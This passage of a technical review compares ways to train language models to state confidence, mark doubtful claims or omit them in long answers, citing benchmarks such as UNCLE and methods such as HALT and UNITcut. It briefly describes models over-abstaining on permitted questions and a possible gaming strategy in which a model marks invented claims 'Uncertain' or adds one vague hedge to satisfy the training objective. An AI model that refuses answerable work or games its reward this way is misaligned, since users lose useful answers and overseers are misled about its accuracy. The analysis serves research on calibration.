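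A score should depend on its own sentence and not on the scores before it. A test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that LoVeC's scores don't meet this condition, although they claim otherwise. When they hid the earlier scores from the model trained with reinforcement learning, its rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They suggest that the earlier scores act as an anchor that helps the model judge the current sentence. The unfamiliar input format could also explain the drop, so the test doesn't prove that scores influence each other, but it doesn't support the claim of independence either.

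### UNCLE: the same facts in short and long answers

Models are hard to compare when each chooses what to put in a biography, because one may express doubt about a birthday and another about a prize. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same group as LoGU, fixes the contents in advance. It covers more than 1,000 entities in five domains: people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each long question lists the facts that the answer has to include, such as a film's director, release date and running time. Matching short questions ask for the same facts one at a time.

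To find out what a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask it each short question five times. A fact counts as unknown if all five answers are wrong, so a single lucky guess is enough to make it "known". They then compute five measures:

- Factual accuracy is the share of the stated facts that are right.
- Uncertain accuracy is the share of the expressed doubts that concern unknown facts.
- The known-to-correct rate is the share of known facts that the model states correctly.
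- The unknown-to-uncertain rate is the share of unknown facts about which it expresses doubt.
- Expression accuracy is the share of all facts that it handles properly, by stating a known one correctly or expressing doubt about an unknown one.

They tested ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and told them to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. The models rarely did so, expressing doubt about 0.8% to 6.0% of the facts they didn't know in long answers and 0.5% to 5.4% in short ones. Eight of the ten expressed doubt more often in short answers, but the difference matters little at such low rates. Newer models may do better, since the two that Meyer and colleagues tested in 2026 could state their confidence well in short answers.

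The gap between short and long answers becomes large after training or prompting models to state their uncertainty. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with supervised finetuning and DPO on short answers, on LoGU-style long answers, or on a mixture with 70% long answers. They also tried a prompt with ten pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair expressed doubts and the other did not.

| Llama-3-8B | Long: doubts unknown facts | States known facts | Expression accuracy | Short: doubts unknown facts | States known facts | Expression accuracy |
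|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% | 2.4% | 89.2% | 55.8% |
| Prompt with pairs | 11.4% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 92.1% | 13.9% | 44.0% |
| Trained on short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| Trained on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% | 71.3% | 61.0% | 65.0% |
| Trained on both | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 38.1% | 79.4% | 63.5% |

On UNCLE, training on long answers carried over to short ones, but training on short answers helped much less with long ones. Researchers trained the methods in the last two sections almost entirely on short answers, so those methods may also work less well on long ones. UNCLE tests whether models admit doubt, not the percentages they state, so stated percentages may not have the same problem, but this is worth testing.

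Training on long answers raised the share of unknown facts that Llama doubted from 1.1% to 40.7%, but its expression accuracy in long answers, the share of all facts it handled properly, rose by only 0.4 points. It lost nearly as many correct statements of known facts as it gained justified doubts. The same training raised expression accuracy in short answers by 9 points, so Llama could distinguish many of its known facts from its unknown ones, but it used this ability much less in long answers. Mistral-7B did somewhat better, with expression accuracy in long answers rising from 46.9% to 52.0%.

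### Doubting everything and leaving things out

The prompt with paired examples made Llama hedge too much. In short answers, Llama expressed doubt about 92.1% of the facts unknown to it, the highest rate in the table, but stated only 13.9% of the known ones, so the first figure is misleading on its own. Human judges of LoGU's answers also disliked too much doubt. They found answers from the version with a 20% cap on admissions of uncertainty the most helpful, and raising the cap to 60% made the answers noticeably less helpful and less fluent.

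A model could also express doubt only about its last claim, or end with a general remark that some details may be wrong. If training scores only one confidence for the whole answer, such an ending can fully satisfy the training objective without telling the reader which details to check. On UNCLE, this habit would look much like plain overconfidence, because in both cases most of the unknown facts are not marked as uncertain. This is more a risk to design against than a failure observed in these experiments, and requiring a score after every sentence, as LoVeC does, rules it out.

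The most misleading failure is a short answer that looks well calibrated because the model left claims out. The biography of Tora Lindvik with percentages has a Brier score of 0.11. If the model keeps only the first two claims, with the same confidences, the score falls to 0.006, although the model is no better at judging what it knows. Vague claims have a similar effect. Band and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy of their biographies to claims that were less precise but still correct.

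UNCLE's questions list the facts that the answer must cover, so models have less freedom to leave out difficult ones. On open-ended biographies, LoGU raised the factual accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 51.9% to 71.4%. On UNCLE, similar training on long answers lowered it from 58.0% to 51.5%, and raised Mistral-7B's only from 52.7% to 53.3%. The questions and training data differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but one would expect these results if much of LoGU's improvement came from the freedom to leave out difficult facts.

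## Training a model to omit or mark doubtful fragments

Yang and colleagues designed LoGU to make a model state its uncertainty, but much of the improvement came from claims that the model silently omitted. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, by Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (ICLR 2026), describes a method that deliberately trains a model to omit claims. There is evidence that finetuning a model on facts it hasn't learned teaches it to make facts up, so HALT finetunes it only on fragments that it could already get right.

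### How HALT builds its training answers

HALT needs a set of prompts with reference answers, such as maths problems with worked solutions. The procedure for each prompt has four steps:

1. The pretrained model sees four other prompts with their reference answers, picked at random, and then drafts an answer in the same style.
2. A program or another model splits the draft into fragments.
3. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against the reference answer. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this model the evaluator.
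4. A program removes the wrong fragments, and the rest becomes the training answer.

Ordinary supervised finetuning on these answers follows. The finished model then leaves out doubtful fragments by itself, without an evaluator or repeated sampling.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on how the fragments are related. In a biography, the fragments are mostly independent, since a wrong claim about Greenland doesn't make the claim about Bergen wrong. The evaluator therefore judges each fragment separately, and the program deletes the false ones. If all of them are false, the training answer is just "Unsure from here".

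Each step in a calculation builds on the ones before it, so the evaluator looks for the first wrong step, and the program replaces that step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". In one example, the task is to solve 4*x*² + 3*x* − 7 = 0. The draft correctly starts from the standard form *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0, then gets the quadratic formula wrong and arrives at 3 and −10. The training answer keeps the standard form but none of the later steps, because deleting only the wrong formula would leave two wrong solutions.

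So readers can tell that something is missing from a shortened calculation, but usually not from a shortened biography. The biography prompts ask the model to list only facts it is certain about, so the person who wrote the prompt at least knows to expect gaps.

Training a model on its own drafts makes it slightly less accurate than training it on the reference answers. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this by training on the best of five drafts per prompt, unedited. Llama 3 70B then got 76% of its fragments right in maths, against 81% after training on the reference answers. The gap was two points in medicine and three in coding.

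### Errors in the checking

The method's reliability depends on how accurately it splits answers into fragments and checks them. Franzmeyer and colleagues labeled 300 answers from Llama 3 70B by hand in each of their four domains and compared these labels with the evaluator's.

| Domain | How they split the answers | Fragments per answer | Fragments misjudged per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | A model trained to extract facts | 9.58 | 0.27 |
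| Competition maths | Llama 3 405B | 5.54 | 0.63 |
| Medical questions | At full stops | 5.26 | 0.41 |
| Introductory coding | Line by line | 7.85 | 1.14 |

The evaluator misjudged about 3% of the statements in biographies but 15% of the lines of code. The paper concludes that the evaluator is well suited to the task, which seems right for biographies but generous for code. If the evaluator accepts a wrong line, the model learns to write such lines with confidence. If it rejects a correct line near the top of a program, the training answer loses that line and every line below it.

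Franzmeyer and colleagues treat each sentence in a medical explanation as dependent on the ones before it, so they count every sentence after the first error as wrong. But a sentence about the usual treatment of a disease can be true even if the previous one gives the wrong cause. The rule deletes such sentences from the training answers. It also lowers the measured correctness of models that keep writing after an error, which makes stopping early look better than it is. The researchers acknowledge that some answers are neither fully dependent nor fully independent, and suggest that future work could map which fragments depend on which.

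### What HALT gains and loses

Franzmeyer and colleagues finetuned four open models, Llama 3 in two sizes, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and compared HALT with four alternatives:

- Standard finetuning uses the reference answers as they are.
- Random trimming cuts fragments from the end of each answer until the average length matches HALT's.
- IDK, a method by Cheng and colleagues, teaches the model either to answer a prompt completely or to decline it.
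- FactTune, by Tian and colleagues, uses DPO to make the model prefer answers with more true statements. It applies only to the biographies.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, so it is high only if both are. The table gives two F1 scores for each method with Llama 3 70B, except FactTune, which has no result for this model. The first score measures completeness against a full answer, and the second measures it against the number of fragments that the pretrained model got right.

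| Llama 3 70B | Biographies | Maths | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard finetuning | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.44 / 0.71 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.38 / 0.75 |
| IDK | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.19 / 0.48 |
| HALT | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.41 / 0.83 |

Franzmeyer and colleagues claim that HALT has the highest F1 in most cases by both counts. The second count clearly supports this, with HALT ahead in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, but by the first count it is ahead in only seven and ties in one. The second count also especially suits HALT, which trains a model to produce exactly the fragments that the pretrained model got right. In medicine, random trimming does as well as HALT by both counts.

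The clearest result is that all-or-nothing abstention works poorly on long answers. On the first count, IDK's F1 on coding was between 0.01 and 0.05 for the three smaller models. A weak model rarely writes a whole program without a mistake, so it presumably learns to decline nearly everything, including the opening lines it could have written correctly. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), which reviews this kind of training, lists excessive abstention and its opposite, continued hallucination, as known failures.

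*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* reports its main result for a single Llama 3 70B model, trained on equal parts of all four domains with the most cautious setting. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after standard finetuning. The paper gives three different figures for completeness. The abstract gives 53% of the completeness that standard finetuning achieves, the introduction gives 51% without that qualification, and the results section gives an average of 25%. These figures roughly agree if 25% is the absolute value, which would put standard finetuning at about 47%. In that case, the model's answers contain about a quarter of what a full answer needs, rather than half.

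By a rough estimate from these averages, standard finetuning gives about 47 right fragments and 45 wrong ones for every 100 that full answers need, while HALT gives about 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT therefore removes 41 of the 45 wrong fragments but also 22 of the 47 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong fragment does the reader more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. However, this HALT model's F1 is roughly 0.39, below the 0.49 of standard finetuning, so the 4% gain in F1 that the abstract also reports doesn't apply to it.

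GPT-4o-mini also judged answers from the base Llama 3 70B against answers from HALT at a middle setting. HALT won 246 comparisons across all four domains and the base model won 238. HALT won 97 to 50 on biographies and lost by smaller margins in the other three domains. One plausible reason is that leaving out half of a program often makes it unusable, while a short biography is still usable.

### Choosing how cautious the model is

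HALT controls how cautious the model becomes by choosing which drafts to edit for training. For each prompt, the pretrained model writes five drafts, and a program sorts them by correctness. Training on edited bad drafts makes the model cautious because the editing removes most of their content, while good drafts make it more forthcoming. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the cautious training answer gives only his date of death. The middle one adds his approximate year of birth and the fact that he was a Christian saint, and the most forthcoming one also gives his feast day.

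A simplified case shows how this works like a cut-off on confidence. Suppose that each draft solves a maths problem completely or fails at the first step. If training uses the second-worst draft, the training answer contains a solution only when at least four of the five drafts are right. Suppose also that the finetuned model does whatever was more common in training for equally hard problems. It then attempts a problem only if its chance of solving it is above 0.69, since at that point four or more drafts out of five are right about half the time. The same calculation for the other drafts gives:

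| Draft used for training | Worst | Second worst | Middle | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success above which the model answers | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Training answers with any content, if 30% of drafts are right | 0.2% | 3% | 16% | 47% | 83% |

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that too much caution, from training on the worst or second-worst drafts, could bring both completeness and correctness close to zero. The last row suggests why. If the pretrained model is usually wrong, nearly all such training answers consist of "Unsure from here", and a model can fit them well by writing nothing else.

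It isn't clear which drafts they used for their three settings. Their formula numbers the five drafts from worst to best and picks number α × 5, so their α values of 40%, 60% and 80% select the second-worst, middle and second-best drafts. But in describing the experiment, they report using the middle, second-best and best drafts, and explain that they discarded the two worst because of the near-empty answers. The description is more plausible, since the formula's most cautious setting uses a draft they report discarding. In the simplified case, the most cautious model's cut-off would be 0.69 under the formula and 0.50 under the description, so anyone who wants to reproduce the 87% needs to know which is right.

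The choice of draft changed correctness by about 17 points in either direction for Llama 3 70B, and by about 12 for Llama 3 8B. Each setting needs its own finetuned model, whereas readers of stated percentages can each apply their own cut-off. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest training a single model that lets the user set the desired level.

### Marking the rest of the answer

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Add-On HALT, which keeps the doubtful fragments for readers who want the whole answer. The drafts and checks are the same, but the program labels the first wrong fragment and all later ones "Uncertain" instead of replacing them with "Unsure from here". A programmer can then try to repair a doubtful function.

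Llama 3 70B was finetuned on answers with doubtful fragments marked, for maths, medicine and coding, at α = 60%. Correctness rose about as much as with ordinary HALT when the marked fragments were ignored. When they were counted as part of the answer, completeness was close to that of a model finetuned on unedited drafts. The model therefore learned where its answers were likely to go wrong without losing its ability to write full answers. This result is encouraging for marking, but it comes from one model at one setting.

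Biographies were left out because, unlike a calculation, a biography has no natural end, so a model could keep adding statements marked "Uncertain". If marked claims don't count against correctness, the model could invent ten more prizes and mark them all without lowering its score. Using this method on biographies would require a limit on the number of marks, like LoGU's cap on admissions of uncertainty, or a small penalty for marked claims that are false.

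Because the experiment leaves out biographies, it tests only a simple kind of marking, in which the model marks everything after the first fragment it marks. Add-On HALT therefore learns only where to start marking, which is the same point at which ordinary HALT stops. To mark a biography well, a model has to flag a doubtful claim about an expedition but leave a well-known fact in the next sentence unmarked, which this training doesn't teach. Researchers have also trained an "uncertain" marker with reinforcement learning, which the next section compares with other treatments.

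### Removing unfamiliar facts from human answers

HALT edits a model's own drafts by comparing them with an answer key. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) edits human answers instead, and chooses what to remove by measuring what is unfamiliar to the model. Many developers already have detailed, mostly accurate human answers, and the aim is to train on them without teaching the model to invent similar details.

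Their first method, UNITcut, starts by having a language model split each human answer into atomic claims. It then measures the target model's uncertainty about each claim with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a method by Fadeeva and colleagues. At each token of the claim, the target model gives probabilities for the likeliest alternatives. A second model sorts these into tokens that keep the meaning, tokens that contradict it, and tokens that do neither. The score of a token is

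score = *P*(same meaning) / (*P*(same meaning) + *P*(contradiction))

and the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of its token scores.

For example, after "She was born in", a model might give a probability of 0.5 to "Bergen", 0.3 to "Oslo" and 0.2 to "the". "Oslo" contradicts "Bergen", but "the" doesn't, because it could lead to "the winter of 1898". The score of "Bergen" is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. If the model is sure of every other token, the uncertainty of the claim is 1 − 0.625, or 0.375. Ignoring tokens like "the" separates doubt about the fact from doubt about how the sentence will continue.

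UNITcut treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar and removes them. A rewriting model joins each answer's remaining claims into fluent text, or writes an apology if none remain, and the target model trains on the result. Because the cut-off is relative, UNITcut removes a quarter of the claims whether the target model is strong or weak.

Wu and colleagues trained two models on LFRQA, a set of long human answers in seven fields, and tested them on biographies and on WildHallu. They measured truthfulness as the share of claims that a fact-checker confirmed. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a reference model and chose the more informative one, regardless of whether the answers were true. A model's informativeness score is its share of wins plus half its share of ties.

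| Training data | Biographies: truthfulness | Informativeness | WildHallu: truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original answers | 50.2% | 15.6% | 73.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UNITcut | 70.5% | 10.0% | 88.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original answers | 49.6% | 47.5% | 80.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, UNITcut | 54.4% | 39.7% | 83.1% | 45.2% |

They repeated the experiment with smaller parts of LFRQA and with a second dataset mixed in. Truthfulness rose in all 32 comparisons, by 1 to 21 points. Informativeness fell in every comparison for Llama but rose in most of those for the larger Qwen model. When trained on the original answers, Llama also tended to become less truthful the more of LFRQA it saw, but Qwen did not. These results are good evidence that unfamiliar facts in the training data cause some hallucination, at least in weaker models. Because UNITcut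 adds an apology only where no claim survives, Llama's improvement also suggests that a model can learn to leave out what it doesn't know by training on answers that contain only what it does know.

CCP can miss reasoning errors that follow from earlier ones. Wu and colleagues give the example *a* = 2 + 2, *b* = *a* + 1. A model that wrongly writes *a* = 3 and then *b* = 4 may have high uncertainty at the first step and low uncertainty at the second, because 4 follows from the mistake. HALT avoids this problem by treating everything after the first error as wrong. Wu and colleagues use CCP only for questions that ask for information.

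### Listing the doubtful claims at the end

UNITref, their second method, keeps the human answer unchanged and adds a closing section of reflection. If the model is uncertain about one to ten claims, the section lists them. If there are no such claims, it expresses confidence in the whole answer, and if there are more than ten, it warns that most of the answer is doubtful. In one example, an answer about Paris ends by naming the population figure as something the model is unsure about. This is marking at a distance, and since the section repeats each doubtful claim, the reader can see exactly what the doubt covers. (R-Tuning's "I am unsure", by contrast, covers a whole short answer.)

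The answers were about as truthful and informative as after ordinary finetuning, as expected, since the training leaves them unchanged. The lists were much less successful. Wu and colleagues measured them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong claims that the model listed and the share of right claims that it didn't list. A model that lists nothing or lists claims at random scores 50%. UNITref mostly scored between 51% and 55%.

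It did better, between 57% and 72%, when they replaced "wrong" with "uncertain according to CCP". The model had partly learned to report its own uncertainty, but that uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. UNITref trains for what this report calls faithfulness, which here gave readers little warning of false claims.

Wu and colleagues also calculated the best score the lists could have reached with perfect knowledge of the CCP values and the best possible cut-off, which was rarely above 65%. They consider UNITref's performance reasonable given this ceiling. However, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on all of LFRQA, scored 54.2% on biographies, where the ceiling was 64.5%, so it achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over chance. One likely reason is that the model was trained on reflecting on human answers but then had to reflect on its own, which contain different mistakes.

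### Training without an answer key

HALT needs a reference answer for every training prompt. In maths, medicine and coding, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only datasets with step-by-step solutions, because these made the evaluator considerably more accurate. Such data are scarce outside school subjects and exams. The researchers cite earlier work in which 1,000 finetuning examples were enough, but many fields don't have even that many.

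Models may not need correctness labels to learn when to abstain on short answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), six open models of up to 8 billion parameters learned to abstain using their own token probabilities as the training signal. There was no detectable difference in performance between these models and models trained on correctness labels, though the comparison wasn't a formal test of equivalence. The method can't catch errors that the model makes with confidence, and it hasn't been tested on long answers.

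UNITref's weak lists suggest that long answers will be harder, but the missing answer key is not the only difference between UNITref and HALT. UNITref trains on human answers instead of the model's own drafts, and it has to judge every claim, while Add-On HALT only has to find one position in each answer. An informative experiment would run Add-On HALT twice on the same drafts, basing the marks once on the evaluator's verdicts and once on agreement between samples.

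### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

A model that isn't sure of a detail can also make a less specific claim that it is sure of. In an advertisement in February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken almost two decades earlier. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still informative. Omitting the whole claim would have removed this true information along with the error.

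Their method, Selective Abstraction, works on finished answers and involves no training:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It states a confidence for each claim.
3. For each claim below the chosen cut-off, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions and states a confidence for each of them.
4. A program picks the most specific version above the cut-off, or drops the claim if there is none.
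5. The model joins the selected claims into a new text.

With a cut-off of 0.7, the claim that Tora Lindvik studied in Copenhagen (0.60) might become "She studied in Scandinavia" (0.90). The Greenland claim might become "She took part in an Arctic expedition in the 1930s", and the Tromsø claim "She died in Norway". Omitting the three claims would have given the reader no information on these points.

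To compare this with deletion, one has to measure how much information a vague claim keeps. Goren and colleagues count how many entities of the same type the claim could describe:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number in total)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a value of 0.28. By this measure, replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. "X is a person" has a value of 0, so a model can't score well by making trivially true claims.

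They varied the cut-off and measured the area under the curve of error rate against retained information, where a smaller area is better. Making doubtful claims vaguer gave a smaller area than deleting them for every model, on both biographies and LongFact. The average reduction over five models was 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, and the reduction for GPT-5.2 on biographies was 36%. In a simpler method, the model revised each doubtful claim without first writing a series of versions. The full procedure reduced the area by only 7% to 8% on average compared with this method, so allowing the model to be vague seems to matter more than having it write the series.

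Goren and colleagues also told the models to match their level of detail to their uncertainty as they wrote. For the same amount of information, this gave an error rate about 12 points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact than editing the text afterward. A model could be finetuned on the edited texts to write such answers directly, but Goren and colleagues didn't try this.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, came closer to it. The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups them by meaning. It then forms larger and larger sets by starting with the most frequent answer and adding the ones most similar to it. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that should cover the answers in the set and exclude the others. For example, if the sampled answers for the largest American city are Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, a set with the first two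 becomes "a coastal city". This claim is true, although the model's most frequent answer, Los Angeles, is false.

How large the set has to be depends on how often the model's samples contain the truth. Jiang and colleagues use a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test, which tries different sizes on held-out questions with known answers and keeps those that pass a test for a low enough error rate. The developer chooses the permitted error rate and the probability with which the guarantee should hold. The guarantee applies only to questions that resemble the held-out ones. (Goren and colleagues choose their cut-off in a similar way, and over 500 trials per dataset the error rate stayed close to the target.)

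Jiang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. The vaguer answers were right much more often than the specific ones the model gave when it could abstain. The comparison matched declining, say, 40% of the questions with making claims that cover 40% of the sampled answers, and it isn't obvious that a reader loses equally from both. In a hand check of 53 vague claims, the claims covered 91% of the answers in the sets they were meant to describe, but about a fifth of the answers they covered were outside those sets.

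Sampling 100 answers for every question takes a lot of compute, so they finetuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples to do the rewriting in one step. The prompt contains a claim and one of four confidence levels, from a guess to certainty, and the model makes the claim as vague as that level requires. On claims from biographies, the share that a fact-checker confirmed rose with the confidence level, while Llama without this finetuning didn't follow the levels consistently. One finetuned model can therefore cover several degrees of caution, which HALT can't do. But it only rewrites single claims that a model has already written, and the score counts a vague claim as much as a specific one, so the rise doesn't show how much useful detail remained. The rewriting also doesn't mark where it removed detail, so a reader of "She studied in Scandinavia" can't tell whether the model was unsure of the city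 or left it out for another reason.

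## Comparing stated confidence, marking and omission on the same task

An evaluator has to put answers with percentages, answers with marks and shortened answers into the same form to compare them. A cut-off can turn percentages into marks or omissions, but marks and omissions can't be turned back into percentages, so most direct comparisons apply a cut-off to the stated confidence and score the fragments that remain.

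### Scoring one answer several ways

The biography of Tora Lindvik has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20, and the first three claims are true. The squared differences are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.04, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.1145. The table shows the effect of different cut-offs on the same five claims if a full biography needs five facts. In the last two columns, each true claim earns one point.

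| Cut-off | Claims kept | Correctness | Completeness | Points if a wrong claim costs 1 | Points if a wrong claim costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60% | 60% | 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 75% | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 100% | 40% | 2 | 2 |

A cut-off of 0.5 is better than none for any reader, since it removes only the false claim about Tromsø. Raising it to 0.7 removes one true claim and one false one, and whether that helps depends on how much harm a false claim does.

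Suppose a right claim earns 1 point, a wrong claim loses λ points and an omitted claim scores 0. This is the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues with λ in place of *t*/(1 − *t*). Solving λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) for *t* gives the best confidence cut-off for keeping a claim, λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.75 for λ = 3. The cut-off only works if the confidences are calibrated. If a model gives 80% confidence to claims that are right 60% of the time, a reader with λ = 3 will keep them and lose an average of 0.6 points per claim.

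Marks are harder to score. If the evaluator ignores marked claims, marking scores the same as omission, and if the evaluator counts them, it scores the same as an unedited answer. Neither method gives credit for letting the reader see the Copenhagen claim and know to check it. A fairer method treats each label, marked or unmarked, as a confidence equal to the accuracy of the claims that carry it. With a cut-off of 0.7, both unmarked claims are right and one of the three marked ones is, so the labels stand for 100% and 33%. Their Brier score is 0.133, which is worse than the 0.1145 of the percentages, even though the labels' confidences were set after the claims had been checked.

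The Brier score averages over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, as shown in the derivation of the RLCR reward, while the points in the table apply to one reader with one λ. A model trained for a single λ can therefore score more points than a well-calibrated model at that λ but do badly at another.

### Abstention trained for one cost of error

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, compared stated confidence with abstention. To train abstention, they used Reinforced Hesitation, which is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five values of λ on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained another copy with an RLCR-style reward and applied the cut-off λ/(1 + λ) to its stated confidence. Each problem has a single final answer,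 so omitting it is the same as abstaining.

In theory, the two methods should tie if the answers are the same and the stated confidence is calibrated, because the cut-off already gives the best decision for every λ. The table gives the results in points per 100 problems, calculated from the published rates of right and wrong answers. The "best cut-off" column uses whichever of the five cut-offs scored highest in hindsight.

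| λ | Prescribed cut-off | Stated confidence, prescribed cut-off | Stated confidence, best cut-off | Abstention trained for this λ | Abstention trained for λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 85.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 35.4 | 25.3 |

Trained abstention and stated confidence perform equally well when errors carry no penalty, but abstention does better as the penalty grows. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity does better if it learns only whether to answer, rather than learning to state accurate confidence across the whole scale.

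Part of the gap, though, comes from miscalibration. Answers with a stated confidence between 0.50 and 0.67 were right 80% of the time, so a reader with λ = 2 should have kept them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.50 closes about three quarters of the gap. At λ = 10, answers between 0.83 and 0.91 were right 92% of the time, and keeping them closes about a third of the gap. A developer could have found these corrections with held-out questions. The remaining 12 points at λ = 10 are a real advantage for trained abstention in this experiment.

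The RLCR model also used its scale unevenly. Raising the cut-off from 0.67 to 0.83 barely changed what it answered, but raising it to 0.91 increased the share of declined problems from 13% to 55%. Because so many answers were bunched just below 0.91, a small error in calibration has a large effect.

The last column counts against the main argument for stated confidence, which is that each reader can choose a cut-off. At λ = 1, a single model trained to abstain at λ = 2 did about as well as the confidence model, and at every higher λ it did better, even when the confidence model used its best cut-off. Being able to choose a cut-off was an advantage here only when errors carried little or no penalty.

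That may be because the model solved 88% of the problems, which left few borderline cases. On medical exam questions from MedMCQA, where Qwen3-1.7B was right only half the time, training a model for the wrong reader did much more harm. The copy trained with λ = 1 answered 54% of the questions and was right on 59% of those. It earned 10 points per 100 questions for a reader with λ = 1, but would lose 77 for a reader with λ = 5. The copy trained with λ = 5 answered 7% of the questions and earned less than 2 points for the λ = 5 reader, and the one trained with λ = 10 declined nearly every question. Mohamadi and colleagues did not run the RLCR comparison on these questions, where a stated confidence would have been most useful.

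#### What an abstention tells the reader

Models trained to abstain do so mostly on difficult problems. The λ = 1 model usually declined 154 of the 2,538 maths problems, and the model that always answers got 34% of these right, compared with 88% overall. The λ = 10 model usually declined 878, and the always-answering model got 75% of these right. Declining them is correct for a reader with λ = 10, who needs an answer to have a 91% chance of being right to break even, but most of the missing answers would have been right.

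A model can also answer "I don't know" because of a limit on response length. In separate experiments on logic puzzles, training capped each response at 4,096 tokens. Of the 44 abstentions Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% referred to time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and only 23% described the puzzle as too hard. In one case, the λ = 10 model followed the same steps as a successful solution but abstained just before the end.

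#### Recovering degrees from several models

Several models trained with different penalties can together give a rough confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues ask the most cautious model first and pass the problem to the next one whenever a model declines. They use this cascade to save computation, since it needs 1.58 queries per problem on average and gets 90.0% right, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 answers. Their results also show how reliable the answers are at each stage:

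| First model to answer | λ = 10 | λ = 5 | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems | 65.6% | 22.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 96% | 88% | 83% | 75% | 32% |

The stage at which an answer appears therefore gives a five-level confidence scale, and accuracy falls as the confidence level falls. A developer has to train five models to get this scale, whereas RLCR trains one.

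### Stating the cost in the prompt

Training one model and stating the penalty λ in the prompt would be simpler than training a separate model for each value. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by drawing λ at random for each maths problem. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained with the average penalty, 3.6.

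One possible reason is how reinforcement learning scores outputs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where *t* is the cut-off in the prompt. Training compares each output with the other outputs for the same question. If all of them are answers, raising *t* lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison cancels out the change. The model therefore learns about the cut-off only from sets of outputs that contain both answers and abstentions, and a model that rarely abstains produces few of those.

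Without such training, how often models abstain depends much more on the wording of the prompt than on the points it offers for abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of their finetuning. The prompt gave *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher *t* should make models abstain more often.

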